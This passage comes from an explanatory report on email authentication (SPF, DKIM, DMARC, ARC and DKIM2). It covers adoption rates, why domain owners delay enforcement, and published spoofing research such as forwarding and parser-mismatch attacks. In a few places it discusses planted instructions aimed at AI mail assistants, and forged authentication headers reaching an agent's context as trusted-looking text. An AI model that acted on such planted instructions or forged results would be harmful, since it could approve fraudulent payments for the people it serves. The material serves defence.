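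The 2026 version replaces the list with a search through DNS. The server starts with the full domain and removes one part at a time from the left, looking for a DMARC record at each stage. It normally treats the shortest name that has a record as the organisation's domain. Tags in the records let an owner mark a different boundary, or let the operator of an ending such as "co.uk" indicate that the names beneath it belong to separate organisations. The server skips some parts of very long domains to limit each search to eight queries, so that nobody can overload it by sending mail from a domain with hundreds of parts.

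Under relaxed alignment, anyone who controls a subdomain's DNS records can send mail that passes DMARC for the main domain, so an organisation has to trust whoever runs its subdomains.

### A message that passes SPF and DKIM but fails DMARC

Suppose the finance employee's company receives an invoice with these details:

| Part of the message | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Address of the connecting machine | 192.0.2.25 |
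| Envelope sender | bounces@bulkmail.example |
| Signing domain in the DKIM signature | bulkmail.example |
| From line | accounts@supplier.example |

For SPF, the company's server takes the domain bulkmail.example from the envelope sender and fetches its SPF record. The record permits addresses that begin with 192.0.2, so SPF passes. For DKIM, the server fetches the public key of bulkmail.example and finds the signature valid, so DKIM passes too.

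Both results are correct, because the message came from a machine the bulk-mail service uses and nobody has changed the signed content since the service signed it. But the server has not yet looked up anything about the supplier, whose name is the only one the employee or the assistant is likely to notice.

To check DMARC, the server takes supplier.example from the From line and looks up the supplier's DMARC record. It then compares supplier.example with bulkmail.example, the only domain that passed. The two domains belong to different organisations, so neither pass counts and DMARC fails.

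The failure doesn't prove the invoice is forged. A criminal with an account at the bulk-mail service could have sent it, but so could the supplier, if it had hired the service and forgotten to set up the records. Herr and Levine describe a failing message as "not necessarily associated" with the domain in its From line because some authorised mail fails. The supplier could fix this by having the service sign with a key published under supplier.example. The next invoice would then pass because of its DKIM signature, even if the envelope sender stayed the same.

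### What the domain owner can ask for

The supplier's DMARC record might look like this:

```
_dmarc.supplier.example.  IN TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@supplier.example"
```

The "v" tag identifies the text as a DMARC record. The "p" tag contains the owner's request for how receiving servers should handle mail that fails, and "rua" gives an address where they can send regular summary reports. These reports show the owner which machines are sending mail under its domain, including legitimate services that it forgot to set up. The record doesn't set an alignment mode, so relaxed alignment applies. Other optional tags set a separate policy for subdomains or mark the policy as a test.

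The request affects what happens to the failed invoice:

- Under p=none, the supplier expresses no preference. The company's server must handle the invoice as it would have done without the record, so the invoice goes through the usual spam filters and may well reach the inbox.
- Under p=quarantine, the supplier asks receivers to treat the invoice as suspicious. They typically deliver such mail to the spam folder.
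- Under p=reject, the supplier regards the failure as a clear sign that the use of its domain is not valid. A server that honours the request normally refuses the invoice during the SMTP connection, and a mail assistant would never see it.

The receiving server always makes the final decision. Herr and Levine forbid servers to reject a message only because the policy is p=reject, since a forwarding service or mailing list may have caused the failed check. A server should also consider other evidence, such as how the domain's authenticated mail usually arrives. Without other evidence, it must treat the message as if the policy were p=quarantine. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take these precautions, and that servers often reject mailing-list messages because of p=reject.

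The invoice fails DMARC under all three policies. If the supplier publishes p=none, the invoice may still reach the assistant's mailbox like any other email, but the company's server records the failure. The operator could have its software hold any payment request that fails DMARC, whatever the supplier's policy.

### What a pass means

If the supplier sends an invoice from its own mail server and it passes DMARC, the owner of supplier.example has authorised this use of the domain. A criminal's mail can also pass DMARC for a domain the criminal owns. Herr and Levine state that a pass implies nothing about the value of the message or the honesty of the domain's owner, and they allow servers to reject mail that passes.

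This authorisation is narrower than the kind an agent needs, because it covers sending mail under the supplier's name but not the payment requested in the mail.

Even the narrower claim is only as reliable as the domain owner's records. Some owners have published SPF lists that cover very large networks, so a stranger who can send mail from one of those networks may get a pass the owner never intended. The working group behind the 2026 version of DMARC debated dropping SPF from it but did not reach agreement. All three checks also depend on correct answers from DNS. An attacker who can forge those answers can make an unaligned message appear aligned. Owners can sign their DNS records so that receivers can detect such forgeries.

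A pass at least helps the company judge a message by its domain's reputation. If good invoices from supplier.example have passed the checks for years, the company can reasonably connect the next message that passes with the same organisation. It can't do that with an unchecked From line, because anyone could have written it.

### What DMARC leaves out

Herr and Levine explicitly limit what DMARC tries to do. Several of the things they leave out matter to anyone deciding whether to act on an email:

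- DMARC does not check the display name. An email from an unrelated domain can show the name of the company's chief executive, as the fake invoices of October 2026 did, and still pass.
- It does not look for similar domains. If somebody registers a domain that differs from the supplier's by one character, mail from that domain can pass on its own account.
- It does not authenticate individual people. The check covers supplier.example but not the word "accounts" in front of the @ sign.
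- It does not analyse content, so false bank details and instructions to an AI assistant have no effect on the result.
- It evaluates no header line except From. A passing message can still contain a Reply-To line that directs the answer to a different domain.

The third limit affects the email in the finance employee's name. If the email passes DMARC for the company's own domain, the assistant has evidence that it came through a source the company authorised, but not of which employee sent it. Whether one employee can send mail under another's address depends on how the company has set up its mail server.

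The designers considered S/MIME, a standard that lets individual users sign and encrypt messages with their own keys. Herr and Levine explain that it was a poor fit for a system based on domains, and that distributing everyone's keys remains a serious obstacle. Some sectors, such as government, use S/MIME widely, but it has never become common across the internet.

### How the result reaches other software

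The receiving server runs these checks before a mail program or an agent opens the message. It can pass on the results by adding a header line called Authentication-Results, whose format Kucherawy defines. If the supplier's policy were p=none and the company's server, at buyer.example, delivered the failed invoice, the line might read:

```
Authentication-Results: buyer.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bulkmail.example;
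    dkim=pass header.d=bulkmail.example;
    dmarc=fail header.from=supplier.example
```

The first item identifies the mail system that ran the checks. Each of the others gives a method, its result and the domain checked.

Software that reads this line has to account for what each method checks. A program that only searched for "pass" would find it twice in this example and could accept the invoice. The result "dmarc=none" is also easy to misread. It means the server found no DMARC record for the From domain, whereas a message that fails under a p=none policy gets "dmarc=fail".

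Using the recorded result is generally safer than repeating the checks later. An agent may open an email days after it arrived, and by then the sender's domain may have changed its list of servers or withdrawn the key, so a genuine message could fail. The server that accepted the message also had direct evidence of which machine delivered it, while later software would have to work that out from the headers.

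But the header is ordinary text, so a sender could forge one that names buyer.example as the checking system and lists every check as passed. The standard format usually has no signature or other protection of its own, so a program can't detect the forgery from the header alone.

Kucherawy addresses this by requiring the company's first server to receive an outside message to delete any Authentication-Results line that claims to come from the company's own system, unless the message arrived directly from another server the company trusts. The server adds its own line only after doing this. Later software should read only lines with an identifier its administrator has approved, and should ignore the header until the administrator has confirmed that the server removes forgeries. A company can also accept results from a particular outside system, such as its mailing-list provider, but only if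 it explicitly chooses to.

An email attached to another message may contain its own Authentication-Results line. Mail servers generally don't remove these lines from attachments, so the line may be forged. Even a genuine one may describe a check done long ago in a different mail system. Kucherawy therefore says that mail programs should ignore these lines in attached emails.

The same problem arises if an agent's mail tool puts the whole raw message into the context window. The server's real line, a forged line in an attachment and a copy typed into the body would all reach the model as text under one tool label. The software around the model can avoid this by reading the trusted line and passing on the result separately from the message. Kucherawy suggests a similar approach for mail systems, using an SMTP extension that would carry the results as separate data that outsiders could not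 write.

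## Why has email authentication spread so slowly and unevenly?

A receiving server can check a message only against records that the domain's owner has published. Most owners either publish no DMARC record or publish one that requests no action against failing mail. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Artem Berezin counted the records of the million most popular domains in July 2026, when SPF was 23 years old. About 46% had a DMARC record, but only about 22% had an enforcement policy, with which the owner asks receivers to quarantine or reject failing mail.

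Domain owners have been slow to adopt email authentication because they do the work while other people's mailboxes get most of the protection. A strict policy can also block their genuine mail.

### From SPF to DMARC

SPF appeared in 2003. Microsoft backed a rival called Sender ID, which checked an address from the message's header instead of the envelope sender, but SPF outlasted it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, first released SPF as an experiment and made it a proposed standard in 2014.

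DKIM, first drafted in 2004, grew out of an earlier signature scheme, DomainKeys, and reached its current form in 2011. It handles automatic forwarding better than SPF. But when a message is unsigned, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues point out in *From Matrix to Metrics*, the receiving server can't tell whether a criminal sent it or the domain's owner doesn't use DKIM.

The IETF tried to fix this in 2009 with Author Domain Signing Practices, or ADSP. A domain owner could declare that it signed all its mail and ask receivers to throw away anything unsigned. Hardly anyone used ADSP, and in November 2013 the IETF declared it "historic", its label for a retired standard.

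Strict policies had already caused problems under ADSP. Herr and Levine mention a case in which receiving servers followed an ADSP policy and rejected messages that had come through a mailing list. The list's software treats repeated rejections as a sign of a dead address, so it unsubscribed the people whose servers had rejected the mail.

Large senders and mailbox providers drafted DMARC in 2011, partly to meet the same need. A message could pass DMARC with either SPF or DKIM, whereas ADSP had accepted only a DKIM signature. Domain owners could also start with p=none and read the reports before they put any mail at risk. The first specification came out in 2015 as an informational document, not a standard.

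DMARC caused trouble in 2014, when large consumer mail systems began to publish p=reject for the domains their customers use. That policy suits a company that sends only its own notices from machines it knows about. But customers of a consumer mail service also write to mailing lists, and receivers began to reject those messages. The list operators, who had no say in the policy, had to change their software.

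### Pressure from governments and mailbox providers

Some governments made DMARC compulsory. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares Chile's cybersecurity rules with those of the United States, the European Union and Britain, reports adoption above 95% in the comparison countries after their mandates. It reports adoption of about 12% across government domains in Chile, where the government's guidance on SPF, DKIM and DMARC is voluntary. The Chilean estimate draws on a study by PowerDMARC, which sells DMARC services, and "adoption" may include records with p=none. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that mandates at least get records published.

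Most other owners felt no such pressure until the companies that receive their mail applied it. In October 2023, Google announced that it would require bulk senders to authenticate their email from 2024 (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo announced similar rules that month, and Microsoft joined them in May 2025.

Under the Google and Yahoo rules, anyone who sends at least 5,000 emails a day to either provider must use SPF and DKIM and publish a valid DMARC record. Otherwise, the provider may send the mail to spam or refuse it. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* reports that Google started blocking mail from bulk senders who broke the rules.

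But p=none is enough to comply. Länge and colleagues note that Google and Yahoo call it sufficient to start with, while Microsoft recommends p=reject without requiring it. All three recommend, but don't require, that domain owners collect reports.

The rules also miss much of the mail that matters in the invoice example. A small supplier may never send 5,000 emails in a day. Android Central's *Gmail could start rejecting suspicious emails even before they reach your inbox* reports that Google's rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to Google Workspace, its service for organisations. Berezin found that Workspace receives mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that have a mail server.

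In May 2026, the IETF published its revised version of DMARC on the standards track, 11 years after the first specification. Before it came out, Länge and colleagues expected the revision to have little effect in the near future because DMARC had taken so long to get this far.

### Adoption since 2014

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) collected earlier counts of SPF and DMARC records and added its own from May 2023. The table combines some of these with a January 2017 count from *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) and rounded percentages from Berezin's 2026 data. Every row covers a list of the million most popular domains, although researchers switched from the Alexa list to the Tranco list during this period.

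| Year | List | Domains with SPF | Domains with DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alexa | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| 2015 | Alexa | 42.2% | 1.0% |
| 2017 | Alexa | 47.7% | 3.1% |
| 2018 | Alexa | 49.2% | 5.1% |
| 2022 | Alexa | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | Tranco | 60.2% | 22.6% |
| 2026 | Tranco | about 62% | about 46% |

DKIM is missing because an outsider can't look up a domain's key without knowing its selector, which appears in the signed mail.

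SPF adoption rose by about 25 percentage points in 12 years. DMARC adoption started much lower but doubled between 2023 and 2026, and Berezin sees a clear jump when the Google and Yahoo rules arrived.

Enforcement has grown too. In January 2017, only about 7,300 of the million domains had a policy of quarantine or reject. By July 2026, about 215,000 did, or 46.9% of the 458,467 domains with a record. But that percentage had stopped rising, and fell by 0.44 points in the last 30 days of Berezin's data. The sender rules are a likely reason, because an owner who only wants Gmail to accept a newsletter doesn't need to go beyond p=none.

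The most common record in the data supports this explanation. It has only a version number and p=none, with no address for reports. About 91,000 domains, a fifth of those with a record, publish it with or without the final semicolon. Their owners can't be using DMARC to prepare for enforcement, because they have not asked for the reports that would show which of their mail fails.

Länge and colleagues measured how quickly domain owners change their settings. They scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025 and sorted the DMARC records by how well they protect recipients and whether they request reports. Their target was a p=reject policy that covers the domain and its subdomains, applies to all failing mail, and includes an address for reports.

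The share of domains with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share that met the target from 13.1% to 14.8%. About 89% of domains stayed in the same category throughout. At the start, 19,625 domains collected reports but had an effective policy of none, which is the starting point the researchers recommend. Eight months later, only about 11% of these had moved to the target or to consistent quarantine. Adoption rose steadily, with no visible jump when Microsoft's rules took effect during the study, possibly because many bulk senders had already published a record to satisfy Google and Yahoo.

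Some of the domains that fell short of the target may have had good reason. Länge and colleagues want every owner to reach p=reject, but Herr and Levine advise against it in the standard for any domain whose users might post to mailing lists, so a university that stops at quarantine could be following that advice.

### Why published percentages differ

Popular domains are more likely to have SPF and DMARC records, so surveys that cover more domains usually find lower adoption. In 2023, Czybik and colleagues found DMARC on 22.6% of the top million domains but on 13.6% of all 12.8 million they scanned. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) covered 251 million domains and found SPF on 31.37%, compared with 54.1% in that year's count of the top million.

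Researchers also disagree about which domains to count. Czybik and colleagues found SPF on 60.2% of the top million domains, but on 79.3% of those with a mail server. The higher figure covers only domains that use email, but the lower one may better measure exposure, since a criminal can also forge mail from a domain that has no mail server. The owner of an unused domain can publish an SPF record that authorizes no machine to send its mail, and about 200,000 domains in the larger scan had done so.

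The share of domains counted as protected depends just as much on how protection is defined. In the first scan by Länge and colleagues, which covered 100,000 domains on a single day, 16.1% had p=reject. The figure falls to 14.4% if the owner must also collect reports, and to 13.1% if the policy must cover subdomains and all failing mail. It rises to about 22% if consistent quarantine with reports also counts.

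*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026. It found that 29% had no DMARC record, 31% had p=none, and the other 40% had enforcement. This enforcement rate is nearly twice that of the top million, probably because the sample consists of working organisations, while a list of popular websites includes many domains that nobody uses for mail.

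Companies that sell DMARC services publish many of the figures on its adoption. EasyDMARC (2026) checked 1.8 million domains and found a DMARC record on 52.1% and enforcement on 411,935, or about 23%. That is close to Berezin's result, but EasyDMARC describes a shift towards enforcement, which its product helps customers achieve, while Berezin describes a plateau. Both descriptions can fit the data, because the number of enforcing domains can rise while their share of all records stays flat. Berezin's employer, the marketing firm Live Direct Marketing, also has an interest in email, but Berezin's count uses daily data from OpenINTEL, a measurement project run by the University of Twente and two Dutch internet organisations.

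### Owners pay and receivers benefit

In the invoice example, the supplier has to set up the records, but the finance employee's company would lose money to a forged invoice.

Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, found the same problem when they asked mail administrators why adoption was so low. One said that a mail provider has little motivation to publish its own SPF record but wants the people who write to its customers to have one. The researchers contacted administrators at 4,000 popular domains and got only nine participants, so the study can suggest causes but can't show how common they are. The participants' own systems fit this explanation, since seven of the eight that the researchers could examine ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records.

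Hu and colleagues use an economic model in which people adopt a protocol when their own benefit exceeds their cost. Each domain that publishes records makes the checks more useful to everyone who receives its mail, so adoption could sustain itself once enough domains have joined. Until then, each owner has a reason to wait. One administrator said that setting up DMARC wasn't worthwhile because too few others had done it.

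The model fits email less well because publishing records and checking them are separate decisions. A company benefits more from checking its incoming mail as more domains publish records, but it can check without publishing any of its own. Two participants said there was generally no penalty for having no records. The owner of a domain that sends no mail benefits even less from publishing, since doing so mainly protects strangers from forgeries.

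Companies that criminals often impersonate have a stronger motive to adopt email authentication. Participants mentioned banks and social networks, which publish records to protect their reputation. Consistent with this, EasyDMARC found that 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had a DMARC record and more than 80% used an enforcement policy. In the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, just over half were still at p=none, the setting without enforcement.

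The 2024 sender rules introduced a penalty where there had been none, and bulk senders without a DMARC record could lose access to Gmail inboxes. But the rules require only that the record exist. Moving on to enforcement brings the domain owner more work and risk, while the benefit still goes mainly to other people.

### Why owners stay at p=none

Before moving to enforcement, an owner has to find every legitimate service that sends mail under its domain. Large organisations often have no list of these services. A university administrator told Hu and colleagues that departments may buy email marketing tools without telling the central IT office. Many administrators didn't have time to track down such tools and stop departments from adding more.

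DMARC reports can reveal forgotten senders, but slowly. Herr and Levine say an owner may need many months of reports to be sure that all its mail passes, depending on how often the owner sends mail. A service that sends one batch of tax statements a year might not show up in the reports for most of that year. Some owners also depend on an outside company to make the changes because it runs their DNS or mail.

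A mistake can block legitimate mail. Suppose the supplier uses a billing service that it never set up for DKIM. Under p=none, customers' servers would treat the invoices as usual. Under p=reject, some would refuse them, and the supplier might not notice until payments were late. One participant in the study by Hu and colleagues said that owners fear they have forgotten something and their own mail will be rejected.

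Some domain owners seem to try enforcement and then give up. Länge and colleagues found 344 domains that began with no DMARC record, published one with consistent quarantine or their target settings, and then withdrew it. The researchers suspect that too much legitimate mail was failing in at least some of these cases, though their data can't show why an owner withdrew its record.

Telling domain owners about errors helps only a little. In May 2023, Czybik and colleagues sent 111,951 emails to the operators of domains with faulty SPF records. Two weeks later, the number of errors in their data had fallen by about 3%. Simple mistakes such as typos were the most likely to disappear, while errors that depended on another company's records were harder to fix.

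Receivers can also work around faults, which makes it easy to leave them uncorrected. One administrator told Hu and colleagues that retrieving a message from the spam folder is sometimes easier than asking the sender to correct its SPF record and resend the message.

### What strict policies do to forwarded mail

Even a domain owner who knows all its senders can't know everyone who might forward its mail. Automatic forwarding usually breaks SPF but not DKIM, so Herr and Levine forbid owners who publish p=reject from relying on SPF alone.

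Mailing lists cause more damage because they often change the message. Suppose the finance employee's company publishes p=reject, and the employee writes to a mailing list for accountants. The list adds a footer, which breaks the company's DKIM signature, and sends the message to subscribers from its own server. SPF may pass for the list's domain, but that domain doesn't align with the company's domain in the From line. DMARC therefore fails even though the employee wrote the message.

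Some subscribers' servers will reject it. As in the ADSP case, the list's software may unsubscribe those people after enough rejections, even though somebody else's employer chose the policy that caused them.

List operators got around this by rewriting the From line. Some put the list's own address there. Others convert the author's address into one at the list's domain, so that bob@example.com becomes bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The From line then uses a domain that the list controls, so the message can pass DMARC. Herr and Levine say that all mailing list software has adopted some such workaround, and that operators accept it as unavoidable.

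Once the list rewrites the From address, DMARC no longer checks anything about the author's domain. A pass shows only that the list's domain authorised the message. A mail assistant that looked for the employee's address in the From line would not find it, and one that read the name inside the rewritten address would depend on the list having copied it correctly.

The 2026 standard tries to limit the damage through advice to both domain owners and receivers. It says that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should avoid p=reject. Owners who still want it should first spend at least a month at p=none and an equally long period at p=quarantine, then compare the results. Receivers must not reject a message because of p=reject alone, without other evidence. Herr and Levine doubt that any of this advice will change what owners and receivers do.

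### ARC and DKIM2

The best-known attempt to repair authentication without rewriting the From line is the Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019. Under ARC, a mailing list or forwarding service records the results of the checks it ran when the message arrived, then signs that record. The final server can then check whether the message passed before the list added its footer, and may accept it despite the later failure.

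But a signature shows only who made the record. A dishonest forwarder could sign a false statement that a message had passed authentication. The final server therefore has to know which forwarders to trust, and there are too many to keep track of. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, report that attempts to build an internet-wide reputation system for forwarders failed. Early users instead kept lists of approved forwarders, which worked between partners and inside single organisations but not across the open internet. ARC also didn't record what a forwarder had changed, so the final server couldn't tell whether it had added a harmless footer or replaced an account number.

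Adams and Levine's April 2026 draft recommends that operators stop deploying ARC between organisations and that the IETF declare it historic. The IETF reopened its DMARC working group solely to make that declaration. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, states that ARC had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact", and schedules the request for approval for November 2026.

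In early 2026, a participant who signed as Seth objected on the group's mailing list, arguing that ARC should keep its status until a replacement such as DKIM2 was ready. The 1 November update of the DKIM2 draft still described ARC as experimental.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a proposed successor to DKIM that would handle changes made to a message in transit. Each system that forwards a message would add its own signature. If it alters the message, it must also add a "recipe", which gives instructions for restoring the previous version. If a mailing list adds a footer, for example, the receiving server can use the recipe to remove it and check the author's original signature against the restored text.

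Each signature also covers the envelope sender and recipient for that step. This helps receivers detect replay, in which someone resends a validly signed message to many people. Ordinary DKIM signatures don't cover the envelope, so they stay valid when a message is replayed.

DKIM2 would let the receiving server identify what had been changed in a message, though the server would still have to decide whether to trust the systems that made the changes. This would help if an invoice's account number changed while the invoice passed through an automatic forwarder. It would help much less if a colleague copied the invoice into a new email, because DKIM2 would treat the colleague's company as the originator.

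DKIM2 is not yet a standard. The November 2026 version is the tenth draft since the working group adopted it, and was written by people at Yahoo, Google and the mail provider Fastmail. Support from two of the largest mailbox providers could give DKIM2 a better start than ARC had. But the repair works only if mailing lists and forwarding services sign their mail and record their changes, and they already have a workaround that gets their messages delivered.

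## Why does email spoofing persist where the checks are in place?

Even if the supplier in the invoice example signs all its mail and publishes p=reject, the finance employee's company could still receive a convincing false invoice. A criminal might send it from a similar-looking domain, from the supplier's own hijacked mailbox, or through a mail service that the supplier also uses. The company's mail server and mail program might identify different senders for the same message. The server might also detect the forgery and deliver the message anyway.

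### A valid pass for a different sender

A criminal can pass every check by registering a similar-looking domain. Silicon UK's *NCSC Programme Blocks 30 Million Phishing Emails In One Month* lists onlinehmrc-gov.uk, refunds-dvla.co.uk and nationalcrime-agency.com among the scam domains that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had taken down in 2017, the first year of its Active Cyber Defence programme. They imitated the tax authority HMRC, the driver licensing agency and the National Crime Agency. The real agencies' DMARC records don't protect against email from these domains, because the receiving server never looks them up.

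Receivers can instead be suspicious of unfamiliar domains. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) note in *Forward Pass*, a study of email forwarding, that services such as Gmail and Outlook may send a new domain's mail to spam, even if it passes all three checks, until recipients have interacted with enough of it.

A criminal who relies on the display name, as in the fake invoices of October 2026, doesn't need a lookalike domain. A mail program that shows only the name hides the domain, which is the only part of the sender line that DMARC checks.

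If an intruder takes over a supplier's real mailbox, everything DMARC checks is genuine, because the message comes from the supplier's own server with the supplier's signature. This is common enough to be part of the FBI's definition of business email compromise, the type of fraud in the invoice example. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes fraudsters who compromise email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meeting applications to get unauthorised transfers made. Domain owners can't prevent this by correcting their DNS records. The company's best protection is the operator's rule about confirming new bank details.

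### Borrowing a trusted domain's servers or signature

A criminal can sometimes get a pass for the supplier's exact domain because the domain's SPF record covers too many machines. Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of the domains they scanned in 2023 allowed mail from more than 100,000 internet addresses, compared with 256 in the earlier sample record for bulkmail.example. Records can grow this large because a domain owner can include another domain's list by reference, so a company that hires a mail provider may authorise the provider's whole network with one short entry.

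Anyone who can send mail from that network may then pass both SPF and DMARC as that company.

Even an accurate SPF list can let spoofed mail through when organisations share a mail provider. SPF was designed when most domain owners ran their own mail servers. Liu and colleagues found that all 16 providers they tested send different customers' mail from shared machines. The providers have controls to stop customers from putting each other's addresses in the From line, but a receiving server can't check whether those controls worked. An SPF pass therefore depends on the provider's internal rules as well as the domain owner's record.

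A criminal can also reuse a signature by replaying a signed message, but can't change the signed text. An old invoice from the supplier would therefore still list the supplier's real account. Replay is more dangerous when the criminal can first get a trusted domain to sign text the criminal has chosen.

In *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (2020), Shen, Wang and colleagues identified three mail services, Yahoo, Office 365 and Alibaba Cloud, that could add a valid signature to a forged message while forwarding it. Liu and colleagues later found a variant of this flaw at iCloud, Hushmail and Runbox. When iCloud forwarded a message forged in the name of a domain it hosted, it signed the message with that domain's key, so the forgery passed DMARC.

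### What the forwarding study found

*Forward Pass* is the most thorough of these studies on forwarding. Liu and colleagues tested four mailing list services and 16 email providers, including Gmail, Outlook and iCloud. They opened accounts at each and set them to forward mail to accounts at all 16 providers. They sent genuine and forged messages using three domains of their own, which had the same SPF setup but different DMARC policies (none, quarantine and reject). They recorded whether each message reached the inbox, went to spam or was refused, and whether the reader saw a warning.

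An attack counted as successful only if the forged message reached the inbox without a warning. All the test messages had harmless text and went to the researchers' own accounts.

The most serious attack combined shared machines with automatic forwarding. Ten providers let users forward mail to any address without the recipient's consent. An attacker could therefore send a forged message to their own account from outside and have the provider's machines forward it to a victim. This bypassed the rule that stops customers from using each other's addresses as the sender, because the message had been written elsewhere. At six providers, including Outlook and iCloud, the forwarded message could pass SPF for the forged domain, and therefore DMARC, even if the domain's owner had published p=reject.

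This put at risk any domain whose SPF record included one of those six providers. Liu and colleagues found that more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains were exposed, as were 32% of American .gov domains, including those of most cabinet departments. In one test, a message in the name of the State Department, which publishes p=reject, reached a Gmail inbox with no warning.

Other attacks relied on lenient receivers. Forwarding often breaks authentication for genuine mail, so Gmail and Outlook accepted some messages that failed the checks if a large provider had forwarded them. The researchers used this to deliver mail that spoofed domains with weaker policies, which for Gmail included domains at p=quarantine.

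A forged message that fails the checks could also pass them after going through a mailing list. If a university hosts a list under its own domain and publishes a DMARC policy of p=none, the list may accept a message forged in a professor's name. The list then resends the message from a server the university has authorised, so the new copy passes. About 10% of .edu domains and 5% of .gov domains were potentially vulnerable. Criminals had already used this method to send phishing emails at the researchers' own institution, which partly prompted the study.

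Liu and colleagues reported the faults to the companies. By the time they published, the responses were as follows:

| Service | Response |
|---|---|
| Gmail | Fixed the reported faults |
| Hushmail | Stopped forwarding mail that fails DMARC |
| iCloud | Did the same, except for domains at p=none |
| Freemail | Stopped forwarding forged mail in its customers' names |
| Microsoft | Partly fixed the faults by rejecting forged mail from domains at p=reject |
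| Zoho | Corrected its handling of ARC and continued to strengthen it |
| Gaggle | Said it would start enforcing DMARC |
| Mail2World | Tried spam filters but remained vulnerable |
| Runbox | Did not consider the faults vulnerabilities, and relied on monitoring accounts after complaints |

Most of the largest services acted, so the 2023 figures probably overstate the current risk from these attacks. But the recipient of a forged message could not have fixed most of the faults. Even if the supplier and the finance employee's company had both set up their systems well, they could still have depended on a forwarding service that neither had chosen. That service may have little reason to change, since its own users don't receive the forged mail.

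### When programs disagree about the sender

Before the employee sees a message, the receiving server, perhaps a forwarding service, and finally the mail program each have to work out who sent it. If the server and the mail program interpret an unusual message differently, the server may authenticate one address while the mail program displays another. Both programs may seem to work correctly when tested alone.

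Separate pieces of software may carry out the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. *Composition Kills*, which summarises work that Chen and colleagues presented in 2020, describes how an attacker can exploit differences between these programs to impersonate a sender without breaking any of the three checks. Shen and colleagues examined the whole chain from sender to reader and reported their findings to the affected companies. Eleven responded positively, including Gmail, Yahoo and iCloud.

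ARC is a system in which a forwarder records the results of its own checks on a message. The forwarding study found that Zoho misread the ARC records that Fastmail added to forwarded messages. Zoho therefore treated forged messages that had failed SPF and DMARC as authenticated and delivered them to the inbox. Until Zoho corrected the fault, any Zoho user could receive forgeries in the name of any domain.

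Developers can fix faults like these one at a time, but email software also has to accept old and badly formed messages, and each program handles them differently. Features that make it less clear who sent a message also make spoofing easier. *FakeBehalf* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied spoofing through delegation, which lets one person send mail on behalf of another. An agent's mail tool adds one more program to the chain, and it may interpret the From line differently from the server.

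### Mail that fails and arrives anyway

A receiving server can detect a forgery and still deliver it. Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, tested how often this happened at 35 popular email services. They forged addresses at 30 well-known domains. Ten had no authentication records, ten had SPF or DKIM but a policy of none, and ten had a strict reject policy. Between December 2017 and January 2018, they sent 1,500 messages to their own account at each service, varying the content and the type of sending IP address.

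At least one forged message reached the inbox at 34 of the 35 services. The other, Hotmail, delivered a forgery with a warning when the researchers spoofed the address of one of the recipient's contacts.

Of the forged mail sent to the four services that ran none of the three checks (SPF, DKIM and DMARC), 94.2% reached the inbox. That fell to 39.3% at the 15 services that checked SPF or DKIM but not DMARC, and 39.0% at the 16 that checked all three. Checking DMARC made almost no difference overall, largely because the owners of most of the forged domains had not asked receivers to reject any mail.

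The domain owner's policy mattered more. Across all services, 60.5% of forgeries reached the inbox when the impersonated domain had no records, compared with 28.4% when it had a strict policy. Gmail delivered 93% of forgeries impersonating domains without records and none impersonating domains with strict policies.

Wang's *Re-examining Email Spoofing in the Context of Spear Phishing* reports that an average of 13% of forged messages still got through when the domain had a strict policy and the service checked all three standards. The rate was zero or close to it at ten of the 16 services that did so, but Fastmail delivered 64% and the Chinese service 163.com delivered 47%. Some providers treated the domain owner's policy as a suggestion and did not always enforce it. These 16 services accounted for only about a fifth of the forgeries of strict-policy domains that reached an inbox. The rest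 arrived at services that didn't check DMARC at all.

Hu and Wang explain that email providers are afraid of losing genuine mail. Few domains published DMARC records in 2018, so a provider that refused everything it couldn't authenticate would have driven its users away.

Providers had become stricter by the time of the forwarding study. Liu and colleagues found that Outlook sent mail that failed DMARC to spam even when the domain's policy was none. Five providers, including Outlook and Fastmail, put forged mail from p=reject domains in the spam folder instead of rejecting it. This is safer than delivering it to the inbox, but a user or an agent that searches the spam folder could still find it. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that Gmail began enforcing its sender rules more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

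### Do warnings help readers?

A provider that delivers doubtful mail can warn the reader. In 2018, only nine of the 35 services did so, and only four showed warnings in their mobile apps. Some mail programs made forgeries look more convincing. When Hu and Wang forged the address of an existing contact, 25 services displayed real information about that person beside the message, such as a photo or past emails. The Czech service Seznam ran all three checks but still put a green tick and the words "trusted address" on a forged address.

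To find out whether warnings work, Hu and Wang recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They presented the study as a survey of email habits. Ten days after the survey, they sent participants a harmless phishing email that appeared to come from Mechanical Turk's technical support, and they included a text warning in one group's copy. Afterwards, they explained the real purpose and let participants withdraw.

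| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Received the phishing email | 176 | 179 |
| Opened it | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Clicked, as a share of those who opened it | 48.9% | 37.2% |

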